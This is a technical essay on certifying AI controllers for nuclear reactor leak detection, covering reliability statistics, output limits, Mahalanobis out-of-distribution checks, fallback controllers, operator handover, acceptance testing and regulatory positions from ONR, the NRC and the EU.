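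Levy and Perl propose a method that they say does provide such a number. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances that the model must tolerate. Testers then measure the model as follows:

1. They take an input that the model classifies correctly, such as readings from a tube rupture.
2. They disturb it at random many times, within the agreed range.
3. Each time, they record the highest score that the model gives to any wrong answer.
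4. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, they use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold.
5. They repeat this for many inputs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The method needs no access to the model's internals, and step 4 lets testers estimate failures too rare to appear in their sample. Step 4 is also the method's weakest point, because a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations out on a normal curve, where a practical sample has few or no points to confirm the shape. When the scores aren't normal, the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one such case, with typing errors in text, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. An error of that size is small for a model that fails about 5 per cent of the time, but it is 17 times the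 failure rate allowed by a target of 1 in 10,000.

The margin in step 5 causes trouble too. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for 99 per cent confidence and a margin *t* requires

*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²)

inputs. For a margin of 1 in 10,000 this is 230 million, or 5,000 times the simple count of 46,050. For the one-in-a-billion target in Levy and Perl's example, an automatic braking system for cars, it is 2.3 × 10^18. They present the example as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to future work.

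The method also starts only from inputs that the model already classifies correctly, so it measures how well correct answers hold up under disturbance. Faults that the model misclassifies even without disturbance must be counted separately. Levy and Perl state that their certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the agreed range.

The regulators' statement is too strong if taken literally, because anyone who can draw 29,956 independent demands in realistic proportions can put a limit on *p*, whether the system is a neural network or a mechanical relay. But it is still right in 2026 if it refers to the total a plant owner needs, which includes *uq*. Neither the count nor the methods of Levy and Perl or Dong and colleagues can supply that total. The regulators suggest getting the required reliability from the rest of the system, for example by using conventional equipment to restrict the AI's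 output to values that are safe even when the AI is wrong.

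## Keeping the plant safe when the model meets a fault it does not recognise

Nobody can yet show that an AI controller will cope with unlisted faults, so engineers have to assume that it will sometimes fail on one and design the rest of the plant to stay safe when it does. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the AI component, and expects a safety argument to rest mainly on the system around it. That system can include limits on the controller's output, a check for unfamiliar inputs, a simpler controller to fall back on, the protection system and the operators.

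### One leak that nobody listed

Each coolant pump has a small heat exchanger that cools its shaft seal. Suppose a tube in one of these seal coolers cracks. High-pressure water from the loop leaks into a low-pressure cooling circuit, which carries it out of the containment. Analysts at real plants know about this fault, but suppose the analysts at this plant left it off their list.

This example uses invented but plausible numbers for a large pressurised-water reactor. The leak begins at 20 gallons a minute. After 90 minutes the crack opens further and the leak grows to 300 gallons a minute. The pressuriser can lose 500 gallons before a low-level alarm sounds, and 4,000 before the protection system acts.

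| Layer | What it has to detect | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Output limits | Nothing, since they apply to every command | Before the command reaches the valve |
| Check for unfamiliar inputs | Readings unlike the reference data | Before the controller's response does harm |
| Simpler controller | A warning from the check, or a shrinking safety margin | While it still has time to work |
| Protection system | A measurement beyond a fixed limit | Within seconds for a large break |
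| Operators | That something is wrong, then what and where | Within tens of minutes |

### Limits on the output

The AI controller at this plant sets the make-up flow. Normally this matches the let-down flow, which is the water that the plant continuously draws off for cleaning. When the level in the pressuriser starts to fall, the controller adds extra water, up to a limit that conventional equipment enforces. While the extra flow is smaller than the leak,

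water lost per minute = leak − extra make-up flow.

The table shows what happens with different limits, ignoring changes in the water's density.

| Extra flow allowed (gallons per minute) | Low-level alarm sounds | Protection system acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | After 25 minutes | After 97 minutes |
| 10 | After 50 minutes | After 101 minutes |
| 50 | After 92 minutes | After 106 minutes |
| 100 | After 93 minutes | After 110 minutes |

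With a limit of 50 or 100, the controller hides the small leak completely, and the alarm sounds only after the crack has opened. With a limit of 10, the operators get 40 minutes' warning before the crack opens. The wider limits keep more water in the loop, but this delays the protection system by less than 15 minutes.

A second limit, on the total extra water, would help. If the controller needed an operator's approval to add more than 300 gallons, it would have to request it after 15 minutes under either of the wider flow limits. This second limit would have to allow for ordinary power reductions, when the loop water cools and shrinks and the plant needs extra water even without a leak.

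Bounds like these work best for a controller with a narrow job. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) describes a learned controller for the level in a chemical tank, where a classic controller could not be used. Bye's first requirement for a similar controller in a nuclear plant is confinement to a limited set of inputs and outputs, so that engineers can test it for its intended job.

Adelard adds that engineers must show that every output within the bounds is safe, including every combination if there are several outputs. This shows only that the AI does no harm. A random number generator with the same bounds would also pass this test, so the plant owner still has to show that the AI is better than a conventional controller.

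An output range that is safe for every listed fault can be unsafe for one that the engineers missed. The engineers will have checked that up to 50 gallons a minute of extra water is safe during the faults on their list. But during the unlisted leak, the extra water replaces water that is escaping from the containment, so people take longer to notice the leak.

### A check for unfamiliar inputs

A program can compare the plant's current readings with a set of reference readings and raise a warning when they are too different. For a controller that also classifies faults, OpenMax could do this. A simpler and more general measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

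*D*(**x**) = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

Here **x** is the list of current readings, **μ** is the list of their averages in the reference data, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how closely each pair of readings moves together. The distance is large when a reading is far from its average or when two readings that normally rise and fall together move apart.

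For two readings, the formula is short enough to work by hand. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the number of standard deviations by which each reading differs from its average, and let *ρ* be their correlation. Then

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

Suppose the make-up and let-down flows each average 80 gallons a minute in normal operation, with a standard deviation of 10, and have a correlation of 0.96. The table compares a busy but normal moment with the leak of 20 gallons a minute.

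| | Normal | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up flow | 95 | 95 |
| Let-down flow | 95 | 75 |
| Ordinary distance from the average, in standard deviations | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.5 | 7.1 |

For the leak, *z*₁ is 1.5 and *z*₂ is −0.5, so

*D*² = (2.25 + 1.44 + 0.25) / 0.0784 = 50.3, and *D* = 7.1.

Neither flow is unusual on its own, and by ordinary distance the leak is closer to the average than the normal moment is. The Mahalanobis distance detects the leak because the two flows have diverged. The check could warn the operators within a minute or two of the crack, well before the level alarm.

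An engineer could have got the same warning by subtracting one flow from the other. The Mahalanobis distance is more useful when there are dozens of readings and nobody has thought to compare the right two. It still depends on the choice of sensors, and a check that left out the let-down flow would miss this leak.

The choice of reference data matters just as much. If engineers use the controller's whole training set, which deliberately contains many simulated leaks, unbalanced flows are no longer unusual, and the leak in the seal cooler could look like a simulated leak somewhere else. Comparing the readings with normal operation avoids this, but the check will then respond to every listed fault as well, so operators can't use it to tell whether the controller has been trained for the current one.

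The single average **μ**, like OpenMax's class means, poorly summarises a plant that runs at several power levels. Measuring the distance to the nearest reference readings instead can avoid this problem, but it takes more computing.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, mainly because these monitors are themselves built from the training data and so share many of the AI's problems.

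### A test on one family of accidents

In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues tested this kind of distance check on the learned imitation of the system code MAAP described earlier. That model forecasts how an accident will develop but doesn't control anything.

All 11,000 simulated accidents begin with the complete loss of the circuit that cools the pumps and other equipment in the OPR1000, a Korean reactor design. The team held back 1,100 accidents for testing. For each of these, the model received data from the first two and a quarter hours and forecast ten readings, such as pressuriser level and core exit temperature, for the remaining 70 hours. It worked in 15-minute steps and used each forecast as an input to the next, so small errors could build up.

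The team counted a forecast as a failure if its total squared error was larger than that of a flat line at each reading's average for that accident. Across four trained versions of the model, an average of 3.8 per cent of the held-out forecasts failed.

To screen out the failures, the team calculated the Mahalanobis distance between each forecast state and the training data, and averaged it over each forecast. The team used half of the held-out accidents to set a threshold that 40 per cent of them would pass, then applied it to the other 550. The screen accepted 36.8 per cent of these on average, none of them failures, and sent the rest to MAAP.

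In one version of the model, the screen caught all 18 failures and accepted 202 forecasts. The true failure rate among accepted forecasts could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, by the same rule of three that applies to controller tests. The team also chose the 40 per cent threshold after comparing several on these accidents, so the result needs confirming on new accidents.

The screen was much worse at finding errors in core exit temperature, the reading that matters most. A forecast can be close to the training data and still get it wrong. Among the accepted forecasts, 8.8 per cent broke at least one of the team's checks on core exit temperature, for example by getting the peak wrong by more than 100 °C. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance from the training data scored 0.90 at ranking the failed forecasts but only 0.58 at ranking these temperature errors.

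The test also provides little evidence about unlisted faults, because the training and test accidents came from the same family. A large distance meant an extreme version of a familiar accident. Jeong and colleagues say that performance on loss-of-coolant accidents and tube ruptures is unknown, and that the distance is not a safety gate.

Using the same screen on a live plant would raise another problem, because it measures how unusual the forecast is. The team warns that a wrong forecast can stay close to the training data. For example, a model trained on one family of accidents might forecast a familiar course for an unfamiliar leak, and the forecast's distance from the training data would then be small. A check at a plant should therefore use measured readings and give an answer within minutes, rather than an average over 70 hours.

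### Confidence scores

Many models also output a confidence score, and engineers could switch control away from the AI whenever the score is low. However, the score usually comes from the same model whose answer is in doubt. Adelard calls such scores approximations at best, and says they should not be treated as probabilities or used in reliability calculations.

Calibration partly addresses this problem. When a calibrated model reports 90 per cent confidence, it is right 90 per cent of the time. Engineers can measure calibration on test data and correct errors in it. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by a constant *T* before softmax turns them into probabilities. With *T* = 2, scores of 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 73 to 62 per cent.

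The correction is only as reliable as the data it is based on. If an unfamiliar leak produces scores of 20 and 10, the same *T* still gives a confidence of 99.3 per cent. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, call calibrated uncertainty necessary but not sufficient. They cite Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who found that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data change. *GURU* describes a product that places AI under the supervision of fixed rules and physics programs. The product belongs to the researchers' own company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it agrees with the arithmetic above.

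Conformal prediction can produce a set of possible faults that is guaranteed to include the right one in, for example, at least 95 per cent of cases. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the cases used to set the method up, and a type of leak that is not on the model's list of faults breaks this assumption.

It seems reasonable to call an operator or switch to a simpler controller when the model's confidence is low, but high confidence should never turn off another safeguard.

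### Falling back on a simpler controller

Engineers call one version of this arrangement the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the plant in normal conditions, and a separate decision program switches to a simple, verified controller when the plant approaches the edge of its safe range. Grosvenor and colleagues trace the idea to work by Lui Sha in 2001 and note its later use in research on aircraft and spacecraft.

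The switch has to happen while the simple controller still has time to work:

margin needed = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to switch + time to take effect).

After the crack opens, a plant that can add at most 50 gallons of extra make-up water a minute loses 250 gallons a minute. If detection takes one minute, switching takes half a minute and the simple controller needs three minutes to take effect, the plant loses 1,125 gallons in those four and a half minutes. The program must therefore switch while the pressuriser still has more than 1,125 gallons to spare.

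What the simple controller does also matters, because an ordinary level controller would add water, just as the AI did, and hide the small leak equally well. For this leak, it would be better to hold the make-up flow equal to the let-down flow, let the level fall slowly, and call the operators. The falling level would make the leak visible, and this is safe for a while because at 20 gallons a minute the pressuriser has 200 minutes' worth of water to lose. Control should then stay with the simple controller until an operator returns it to the AI. Otherwise the two controllers could keep swapping.

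Adelard doubts that a conventional fallback will usually be available, because plants would tend to use AI for jobs that conventional software can't do. Without one, control has to pass to a person. Make-up flow is an exception because conventional controllers already manage it, but this also makes it harder to justify using AI there.

### Protection without a diagnosis

If nobody finds the crack in time, the loop keeps losing water until pressure falls below a fixed limit. The protection system then inserts the control rods and starts emergency injection, even though neither it nor the operators have identified the leak.

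This works because many different faults produce the same few symptoms. A leak can uncover the fuel only by removing water from the loop, and a large loss of water lowers the pressure long before the fuel is uncovered. The right immediate response is also nearly always to stop the chain reaction and add water. Designers therefore need to know how quickly the symptoms appear and how much water could escape through the largest hole, but they don't have to list every possible hole.

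For the same reason, Bye would base the safety claim on the traditional protection system rather than on the AI. Bye doesn't think protection systems are ready for AI, since the nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment in them. Adelard does suggest one possible role, in which an AI can shut the plant down, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. Such an AI should be able to start a shutdown early but never block or delay one.

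Protection based on symptoms can't help if the symptom never crosses its limit. During the first 90 minutes of this leak, a controller with a wide output limit keeps the level normal. The symptoms of the corrosion at Davis-Besse also stayed within their limits, with no AI involved. This protection also can't help if the symptom is misleading, as the pressuriser level was at Three Mile Island, or if no sensor measures the damage, such as stress in the steel of the reactor vessel.

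Sometimes the right response depends on where the leak is. During the leak in the seal cooler, emergency injection keeps the core covered, but water continues to escape outside the containment, where the plant can't collect and reuse it. If the storage tank holds 300,000 gallons and the leak stays at 300 gallons a minute, the water will last about 17 hours. The protection system doesn't locate the leak, so somebody has to find it and close the right valves before the water runs out.

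### Handing over to the operators

*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats the transfer of control between machine and human as a hazard in its own right. It uses the hazard analysis method STPA to list ways the transfer could go wrong. For example, the machine might signal for help too late, or the operator might take over without understanding the state of the plant, or start to take over and not finish.

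At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, according to Mascherona and colleagues, staff did not finish switching the control rods from automatic to manual control, and power rose excessively within about 40 seconds. No AI was involved, but taking over from a learned controller that had been making many small adjustments could be even harder.

How much time operators have depends heavily on the earlier layers. With an output limit of 50 gallons a minute and no other warning, the low-level alarm sounds 14 minutes before the protection system acts. In that time the operators have to notice the alarm, rule out the usual explanations and find a leak that their procedures may not cover. Many reactor safety analyses assume that operators do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes, so the plant can't count on them to respond within 14. A warning from the distance check would give them almost an hour and a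 half before the crack opens.

An early warning is also vaguer. A message like "unusual readings" doesn't tell an operator what to do, so the display should show which readings caused the warning, such as a make-up flow well above the let-down flow. If the warning comes from a Mahalanobis distance, simple arithmetic can identify those readings. A neural network's decision is much harder to explain, and Adelard says that current methods for explaining AI don't produce correct explanations that operators can understand.

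An AI is most likely to hand control to operators when their workload is already highest, such as during a leak, and the handover adds another task. Bye notes that floods of alarms have been a problem in process industries for decades. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which summarises discussions between regulators and nuclear companies, lists attention, fatigue and urgent handovers among the difficulties of human oversight.

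Operators may also lose the skills they need to intervene. Bye asks whether people can still step in after long periods of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will learn how. ONR wants safety cases to consider this where safety depends on people taking over when the AI is unavailable. Bye's "wild idea" is to have a language model give operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them alert. This might work in a training simulator, but in a control room it could teach operators to ignore a correct warning. Regular manual operation and practice on unfamiliar leaks seem safer.

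This evidence comes from a hazard analysis, expert discussion and one incident that did not involve AI. It shows several ways a handover can fail, but not how often it would fail or how many minutes an operator would need. A plant owner would have to measure both in a simulator with its own crews, and the tests should include some leaks that the crews' procedures do not cover.

### Missed faults and needless shutdowns

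Every warning threshold is a compromise between missing leaks and raising false alarms. ONR calls the chosen balance the "operating point" and says it should be part of the system's requirements. Adelard points out that frequent false alarms can stress operators and other equipment, even if the AI has no safety function.

A needless shutdown also carries some risk, because it makes the plant change state quickly and depend on its cooling systems. If a reactor has a small leak once in 1,000 years, and an early shutdown by the AI prevents core damage in one such leak in 1,000, the AI lowers the chance of core damage by one in a million per year. That leak rate is about the measured rate for very small loss-of-coolant accidents. If each needless shutdown has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, one a year cancels the benefit. Both one-in-a-million figures are only illustrative.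 One extra shutdown a year would roughly double the rate at US pressurised-water reactors, which averaged about one unplanned shutdown per year of operation between 1988 and 2022.

Engineers can set a different threshold for each response instead of compromising on a single one. For two readings that follow a normal distribution, the chance that normal operation produces a distance above *D* is exp(−*D*²/2). The table applies this formula to the make-up and let-down flows, with one independent check per minute. The last column shows the smallest leak that reaches the threshold when the let-down flow is average.

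| Response | False warnings allowed | Threshold | Smallest leak detected (gallons per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an operator to look | One a day | 3.8 | 10.7 |
| Switch to the simple controller | One a month | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| Shut down the reactor | One a year | 5.1 | 14.4 |

In this example, reducing false warnings from one a day to one a year makes the check only slightly less sensitive. Real readings usually have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the loss of sensitivity at a plant would be larger. Engineers should set the thresholds from months of recorded operation instead of the formula. A year's records contain too few extreme values to set the shutdown threshold reliably, which is another reason to leave shutdowns to the protection system.

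### Why the failure probabilities can't be multiplied

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. If the AI and its backup each fail on 1 listed fault in 1,000, and do so independently, both will fail on one in a million. However, an unlisted fault can defeat both.

Let *u* be the share of demands that come from unlisted faults. On listed faults the AI and the backup fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on unlisted faults with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. Even if their failures are independent within each group,

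chance that both fail = (1 − *u*)*p*₁*p*₂ + *uq*₁*q*₂.

With *u* at 1 per cent, *p*₁ and *p*₂ at 1 in 1,000, *q*₁ at 50 per cent and *q*₂ at 30 per cent, this gives

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015,

which is 1,500 times the product of the test results.

Multiplying the correct overall failure rates still underestimates how often both systems fail together. Over all demands, the AI fails on about 6 in 1,000 and the backup on about 4 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives 2.4 in 100,000, which is about 63 times too low. When the AI has failed, there is an 83 per cent chance that the fault is an unlisted one, which raises the chance that the backup fails too from 0.4 per cent to about 25 per cent.

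The layers around an AI controller can easily share a gap like this because engineers design them from the same fault list. At the plant with the cracked seal cooler, the list determined the training data, the range of outputs the engineers checked, and the leaks they used to test the simple controller. The layers may also share sensors. If the AI, the distance check and the simple controller all read the same faulty flow meter, all three can be wrong together.

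Duplicating the AI doesn't help much. Adelard says engineers can make the copies differ somewhat by training them on different parts of the data or in a different order, but that the effect is unpredictable. Incomplete requirements or incorrect training data would affect all the copies, so protecting against these problems requires systems that differ much more. Grosvenor and colleagues cite similar experience with conventional digital equipment at nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared-cause failures is software faults present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

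The protection system is more independent than the other layers because it responds to a few physical symptoms, which it normally measures with its own sensors. It can handle a fault that isn't on any list, as long as the fault produces one of those symptoms and the system's standard response is the right one. For the cracked seal cooler, that response keeps the core covered but doesn't stop water escaping from the containment. The best extra defence would be a radiation monitor on the cooling circuit and a valve that closes automatically, but a plant whose analysts hadn't anticipated the leak might have neither.

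## Accepting the system for service, and re-accepting it after changes

Once an AI controller has its limits, monitors and backups, the plant owner has to decide whether to use it. The owner can decide in stages, starting with tests that can't affect the plant. The system gets more authority only after it passes an *acceptance test*, a test whose pass criteria everyone agreed on beforehand.

The results go into a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NCC Group (2026) traces the idea to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988. British offshore operators now have to submit a safety case, as do the owners of nuclear sites.

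For the plant with the cracked seal cooler, part of the case might look like this:

- *Claim:* the AI controller can't hide a leak of 20 gallons a minute.
- *Argument:* conventional equipment limits the extra make-up water to 10 gallons a minute, so the level in the pressuriser keeps falling until an alarm sounds.
- *Evidence:* tests of the limiter and the alarm, and a calculation that the alarm sounds within 50 minutes.

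This argument doesn't depend on the AI recognising the leak, so it also works for a leak of that size in a place nobody listed. It doesn't work for a leak of 8 gallons a minute, which the controller could hide completely. The owner would need a separate argument for smaller leaks, probably based on the water balance.

### Agreeing the operating range and the pass criteria

Engineers start by defining the conditions in which the AI may act. For example, they might allow it to set the make-up flow only above 50 per cent power, with every coolant pump running and both flow meters working. In any other condition, the conventional controller takes over. These limits would exclude the 1977 fault at Davis-Besse, where the reactor was at 9 per cent power. The engineers would also have to test switching between the two controllers as carefully as they test the AI.

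The range can include only conditions that the plant can measure. An unlisted leak can start at full power with every pump running, so the plant can be inside the range during a fault that the AI hasn't trained for.

The pass criteria come next. The numbers below are only examples.

| What the engineers measure | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|
| Listed leaks missed | None in 2,995 independent simulated leaks |
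| Time to warn of a leak of 20 gallons a minute | Under 10 minutes in 95% of runs |
| Left-out leaks mistaken for known faults | At most 10% for each type |
| False warnings in normal operation | At most one a month |
| Extra make-up water | Never above the limit, even if the AI sends random commands |
| Handover to operators | Every crew takes control within 5 minutes |

The third criterion applies to each type of leak separately because an average can hide poor performance on one type, such as a Korean network's poor results on steam line breaks.

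Engineers also have to agree how many attempts the developers get. Suppose a controller at exactly the maximum failure rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developers retrain it after each failure and try again on fresh tests, but the new versions are no better, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent.

The final report might mention only the version that passed. Recording every attempt prevents this, and so does making the test stricter each time.

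### From the factory to limited control

The table shows one reasonable sequence. The people who decide will differ between countries and companies, but the supplier shouldn't approve its own system.

| Stage | Main evidence | Who decides | A reason to stop | What it reveals about rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and criteria | Hazard analysis, description of the data | Owner, after an independent review | A listed leak has no training data | Which listed faults the data lack |
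| Factory test | Hidden simulated tests, left-out faults | Owner's engineers | A dangerous failure that nobody can explain | How the AI handles them in a simulator |
| Site test | Installed equipment, staged leaks | Owner's commissioning team | Real sensors behave unlike the training data | Whether the real sensors reveal a staged leak |
| Operation without authority | Months of comparison with the existing system | Owner's safety committee | Too many false warnings | Very little, unless one happens |
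| Advisory use | Operators' decisions, simulator drills | Safety committee and head of operations | Crews follow wrong advice | How the AI and crew handle them together |
| Limited control | Records of commands and limits reached | Owner, with the regulator's permission if the law requires it | The AI makes a disturbance worse | Only what happens to occur |

The factory test should use the exact version of the model that will go to the plant, on the same type of computer, because a slow processor can deliver a correct command too late. The plant owner needs people who can judge the results. ONR says that owners must act as an "intelligent customer" when they buy AI from a contractor, and that the necessary skills are currently scarce in the nuclear industry. It also warns that suppliers may withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property, so the contract should give the owner access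 to the test data.

While operating without authority, the AI receives live readings and records the commands it would have given, but the existing controller runs the plant. This stage reveals false warnings well because it includes real sensor noise, maintenance and changes in power. If the target is at most one false warning a month, three months without any would support it with 95 per cent confidence.

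This stage provides much less evidence about leaks. At the US rates given earlier, a pressurised-water reactor has less than a 0.3 per cent chance of a tube rupture or a very small LOCA in a year of operation. Even a year-long trial at every such reactor in the US would probably include no tube rupture.

The recorded commands can also be misleading, because nobody carries them out. If the AI commands an extra 10 gallons a minute and the plant doesn't supply them, the level keeps falling and the AI commands more, even though 10 might have been enough. Engineers therefore have to test the AI's control in a simulator, which responds to its commands.

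### Supplying the leaks that don't happen

Staged leaks can fill some of the gap. Many pressurised-water reactors have a second, smaller let-down line for when the main one is unavailable. If the plant's safety rules allow it, operators could use this line to draw off 15 gallons of coolant a minute while engineers withhold its valve position and flow reading from the AI. This would look like a leak of known size in the water balance.

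The test would use real sensors, with their noise and delays. But the water would stay inside the pipes, so humidity, radioactivity and sump levels in the containment wouldn't change. The test would therefore imitate the leak in the seal cooler better than it would imitate a cracked weld inside the containment.

Nobody can safely stage a larger leak, so engineers can take recorded plant readings and add the changes that a system code calculates for a large break. The resulting data contain real noise but also any errors in the code, and they can include false clues, such as the processor temperature that misled the Purdue team's model.

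If the AI will be used to advise operators, they have to take part in the test. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may come to trust an AI completely because it usually works well, and then stop being an effective backup. Drills in the training simulator should therefore include some wrong advice, such as "no leak" during a tube rupture, as well as leaks that the crew's procedures don't cover.

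Drills produce small samples. If all 12 crews at a plant handle an unfamiliar leak correctly, the chance of a crew failing on such a leak could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The simulator also has to reproduce the misleading readings that a real leak would cause. The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators couldn't do this.

For limited control, ONR suggests starting with stricter safeguards and loosening them as operators gain experience. Its example is a machine that sorts waste, where operators can count the mistakes in thousands of items. A leak controller could run for years without a leak occurring, so its record might justify relaxing a limit that causes trouble in normal operation, but not one that protects against leaks.

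### What regulators ask for

Under ONR's published principles, the justification for a computer-based safety system should have two parts. *Production excellence* means that the supplier followed accepted standards from the first specification onwards, managed quality properly and tested every function. *Independent confidence-building measures* are checks of the finished system and the test programme by people outside the supplier.

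An independent team assessing a leak controller could write its own fault list, choose which faults to hold out and run its own search for failures. It should use a different system code if possible, because a second team using the same code would repeat the code's errors. Production excellence is harder to show, because a learned model's response usually can't be traced to a design decision. Adelard suggests that ONR consider replacing the two-part approach with more detailed claims and evidence about particular properties of a system.

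Adelard's two risk tables, introduced earlier, help decide how much evidence a system needs. A controller that adjusts make-up flow within a band has limited control, which is a medium risk on the first table. It is also a medium risk on the second table if its failures have a minor effect on safety functions but are hard to detect, as when its adjustments hide a leak. An AI that alone decides when to start emergency cooling would be a high risk on the second table if its failures were hard to detect. Neither table accounts for how often the AI fails.

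Adelard recommends starting with systems that have almost no effect on safety, then moving to ones that conventional equipment can limit. It expects the first AI components to appear in low-integrity roles within one to five years, and critical uses, such as those in control rooms, to become justifiable in three to ten years.

ONR has tried out the process on real proposals. Its latest project, reported in April 2026, covered AI that checks X-ray images of welds and AI that sorts nuclear waste. ONR found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, although the report isn't a formal regulatory position. Defective welds are rare, like leaks, and ONR wants owners to decide at the outset whether synthetic data or data from other uses can make up for the shortage of real examples. People can re-examine an X-ray the next day, but they may have only minutes to check the AI's answer during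 a leak.

The 2024 paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC makes the same distinction, dividing AI systems into four regions by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. A leak controller with an important safety role would be in the region where both are high. People may not have time to check such a system's output, so either the AI must work or sturdier equipment must limit the harm when it doesn't.

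The paper also gives an example of an indirect effect. An AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine, which then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown may require the reactor's protection system to act. An acceptance test that checked only the accuracy of the maintenance advice would miss this. The paper sets no requirements, and approval by one of the three regulators doesn't bind the others.

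### The US rules

The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to look for gaps in its rules. The institute examined more than 500 regulatory guides, according to the NRC, and found 71 with potential gaps. Nuclear Engineering International describes the results, several of which bear directly on coolant leaks:

- Guides on testing before start-up name the systems to test, and AI may not be among them. The institute expects full testing of any AI in a safety system, including how it behaves when its software malfunctions.
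- A fail-safe design should actively identify inputs that are very different from the data used in development.
- Regulations on modelling emergency core cooling call for models based on physics. A fast learned imitation of a system code therefore couldn't replace that code in the official calculations, however accurate it was.

The institute also recommended guidance on systematic testing and documentation for rare events. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported that the NRC staff considering this preferred separate guidance for each use of AI over writing new regulations, relying on industry-wide AI standards or making no change. Dennis noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

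In November 2026, the NRC described the existing framework on its website as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that might need clarification. The institute's findings support this in that few rules forbid AI. But plant owners still have no official figure for how many simulated leaks, or how many faults left out of training, would be enough.

The NRC's proposed rule for microreactors deals with autonomy differently. To qualify, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, an applicant must show that the worst accident considered would give a person outside the site no more than 1 rem of radiation, and the reactor may contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. A large pressurised-water reactor holds several times that amount, but NuScale's small one would be under the fuel limit.

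Reactors that qualify could run remotely or autonomously, and under NRC's *Proposed Part 57* their owners could also make more changes without a licence amendment. The safety argument for these reactors is mainly that they can do only limited harm. If nobody has to act quickly after a leak to protect the public, an AI that misses the leak may damage the reactor without endangering people nearby.

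The Breakthrough Institute, which broadly supports the proposal, wants the NRC to explain how an owner would show, at first and throughout the plant's life, that operators don't need to act. An AI controller makes this harder to show. For example, a reactor might be safe if everyone leaves its valves alone but unsafe if the AI opens the wrong one. The analysis of the worst accident should therefore include the worst commands the AI can give.

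An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule, according to NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The rule was apparently not yet final on 28 October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order.

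### A trial safety case

RegLab let regulators and companies practise on an invented application. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) coordinates the project, and about 30 people, including regulators, plant owners and AI developers, met in Toronto in October 2025 for its first in-person workshop, according to the NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how project participants worked on a mock safety case for an AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They considered using such an AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits, which led them to put more emphasis on having several different barriers against an accident. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models, verifying the data independently, and setting tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions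 it was trained on.

They also concluded that explaining an AI's answer isn't enough when a mistake could have serious consequences. This seems right for leaks. A display might correctly show that the AI ruled out a leak because the sump level was normal, but the sump level is also normal in a tube rupture.

The exercise tested the argument well but couldn't test an AI's performance, because the application was hypothetical. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* includes in its subjects for future work standards for testing AI, practical boundaries for its use and ways to manage the remaining risk. An owner would need these to set pass criteria. OECD NEA (2025) planned three more cycles for 2026 and 2027, including one on using AI to develop safety cases.

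### Standards and the EU AI Act

An owner can't yet rely on a standard to settle these questions. Adelard judged in March 2026 that AI standards weren't mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing such systems. The table summarises what the main documents require.

| Document | Position | Data coverage | Unforeseen faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | General safety standard, second edition from 2010 | No specific rules for training data | Asks for hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances |
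| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report from 2024, without binding requirements | Discusses data as a source of risk | Describes methods, but sets no test to pass |
| IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 | Nuclear standards for computers and software, not written for AI | No specific rules for training data | Rely on specified behaviour and thorough checking |
| EU AI Act | Law since August 2024, with duties that start in stages | Data must be "sufficiently representative" and as complete as possible | Covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, then monitoring in use |

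IEC 61508 defines the safety integrity levels (SILs). Its software tables advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice covers only one use of AI, but it shows how cautious the committee was in 2010. Work on a third edition was still under way in 2025.

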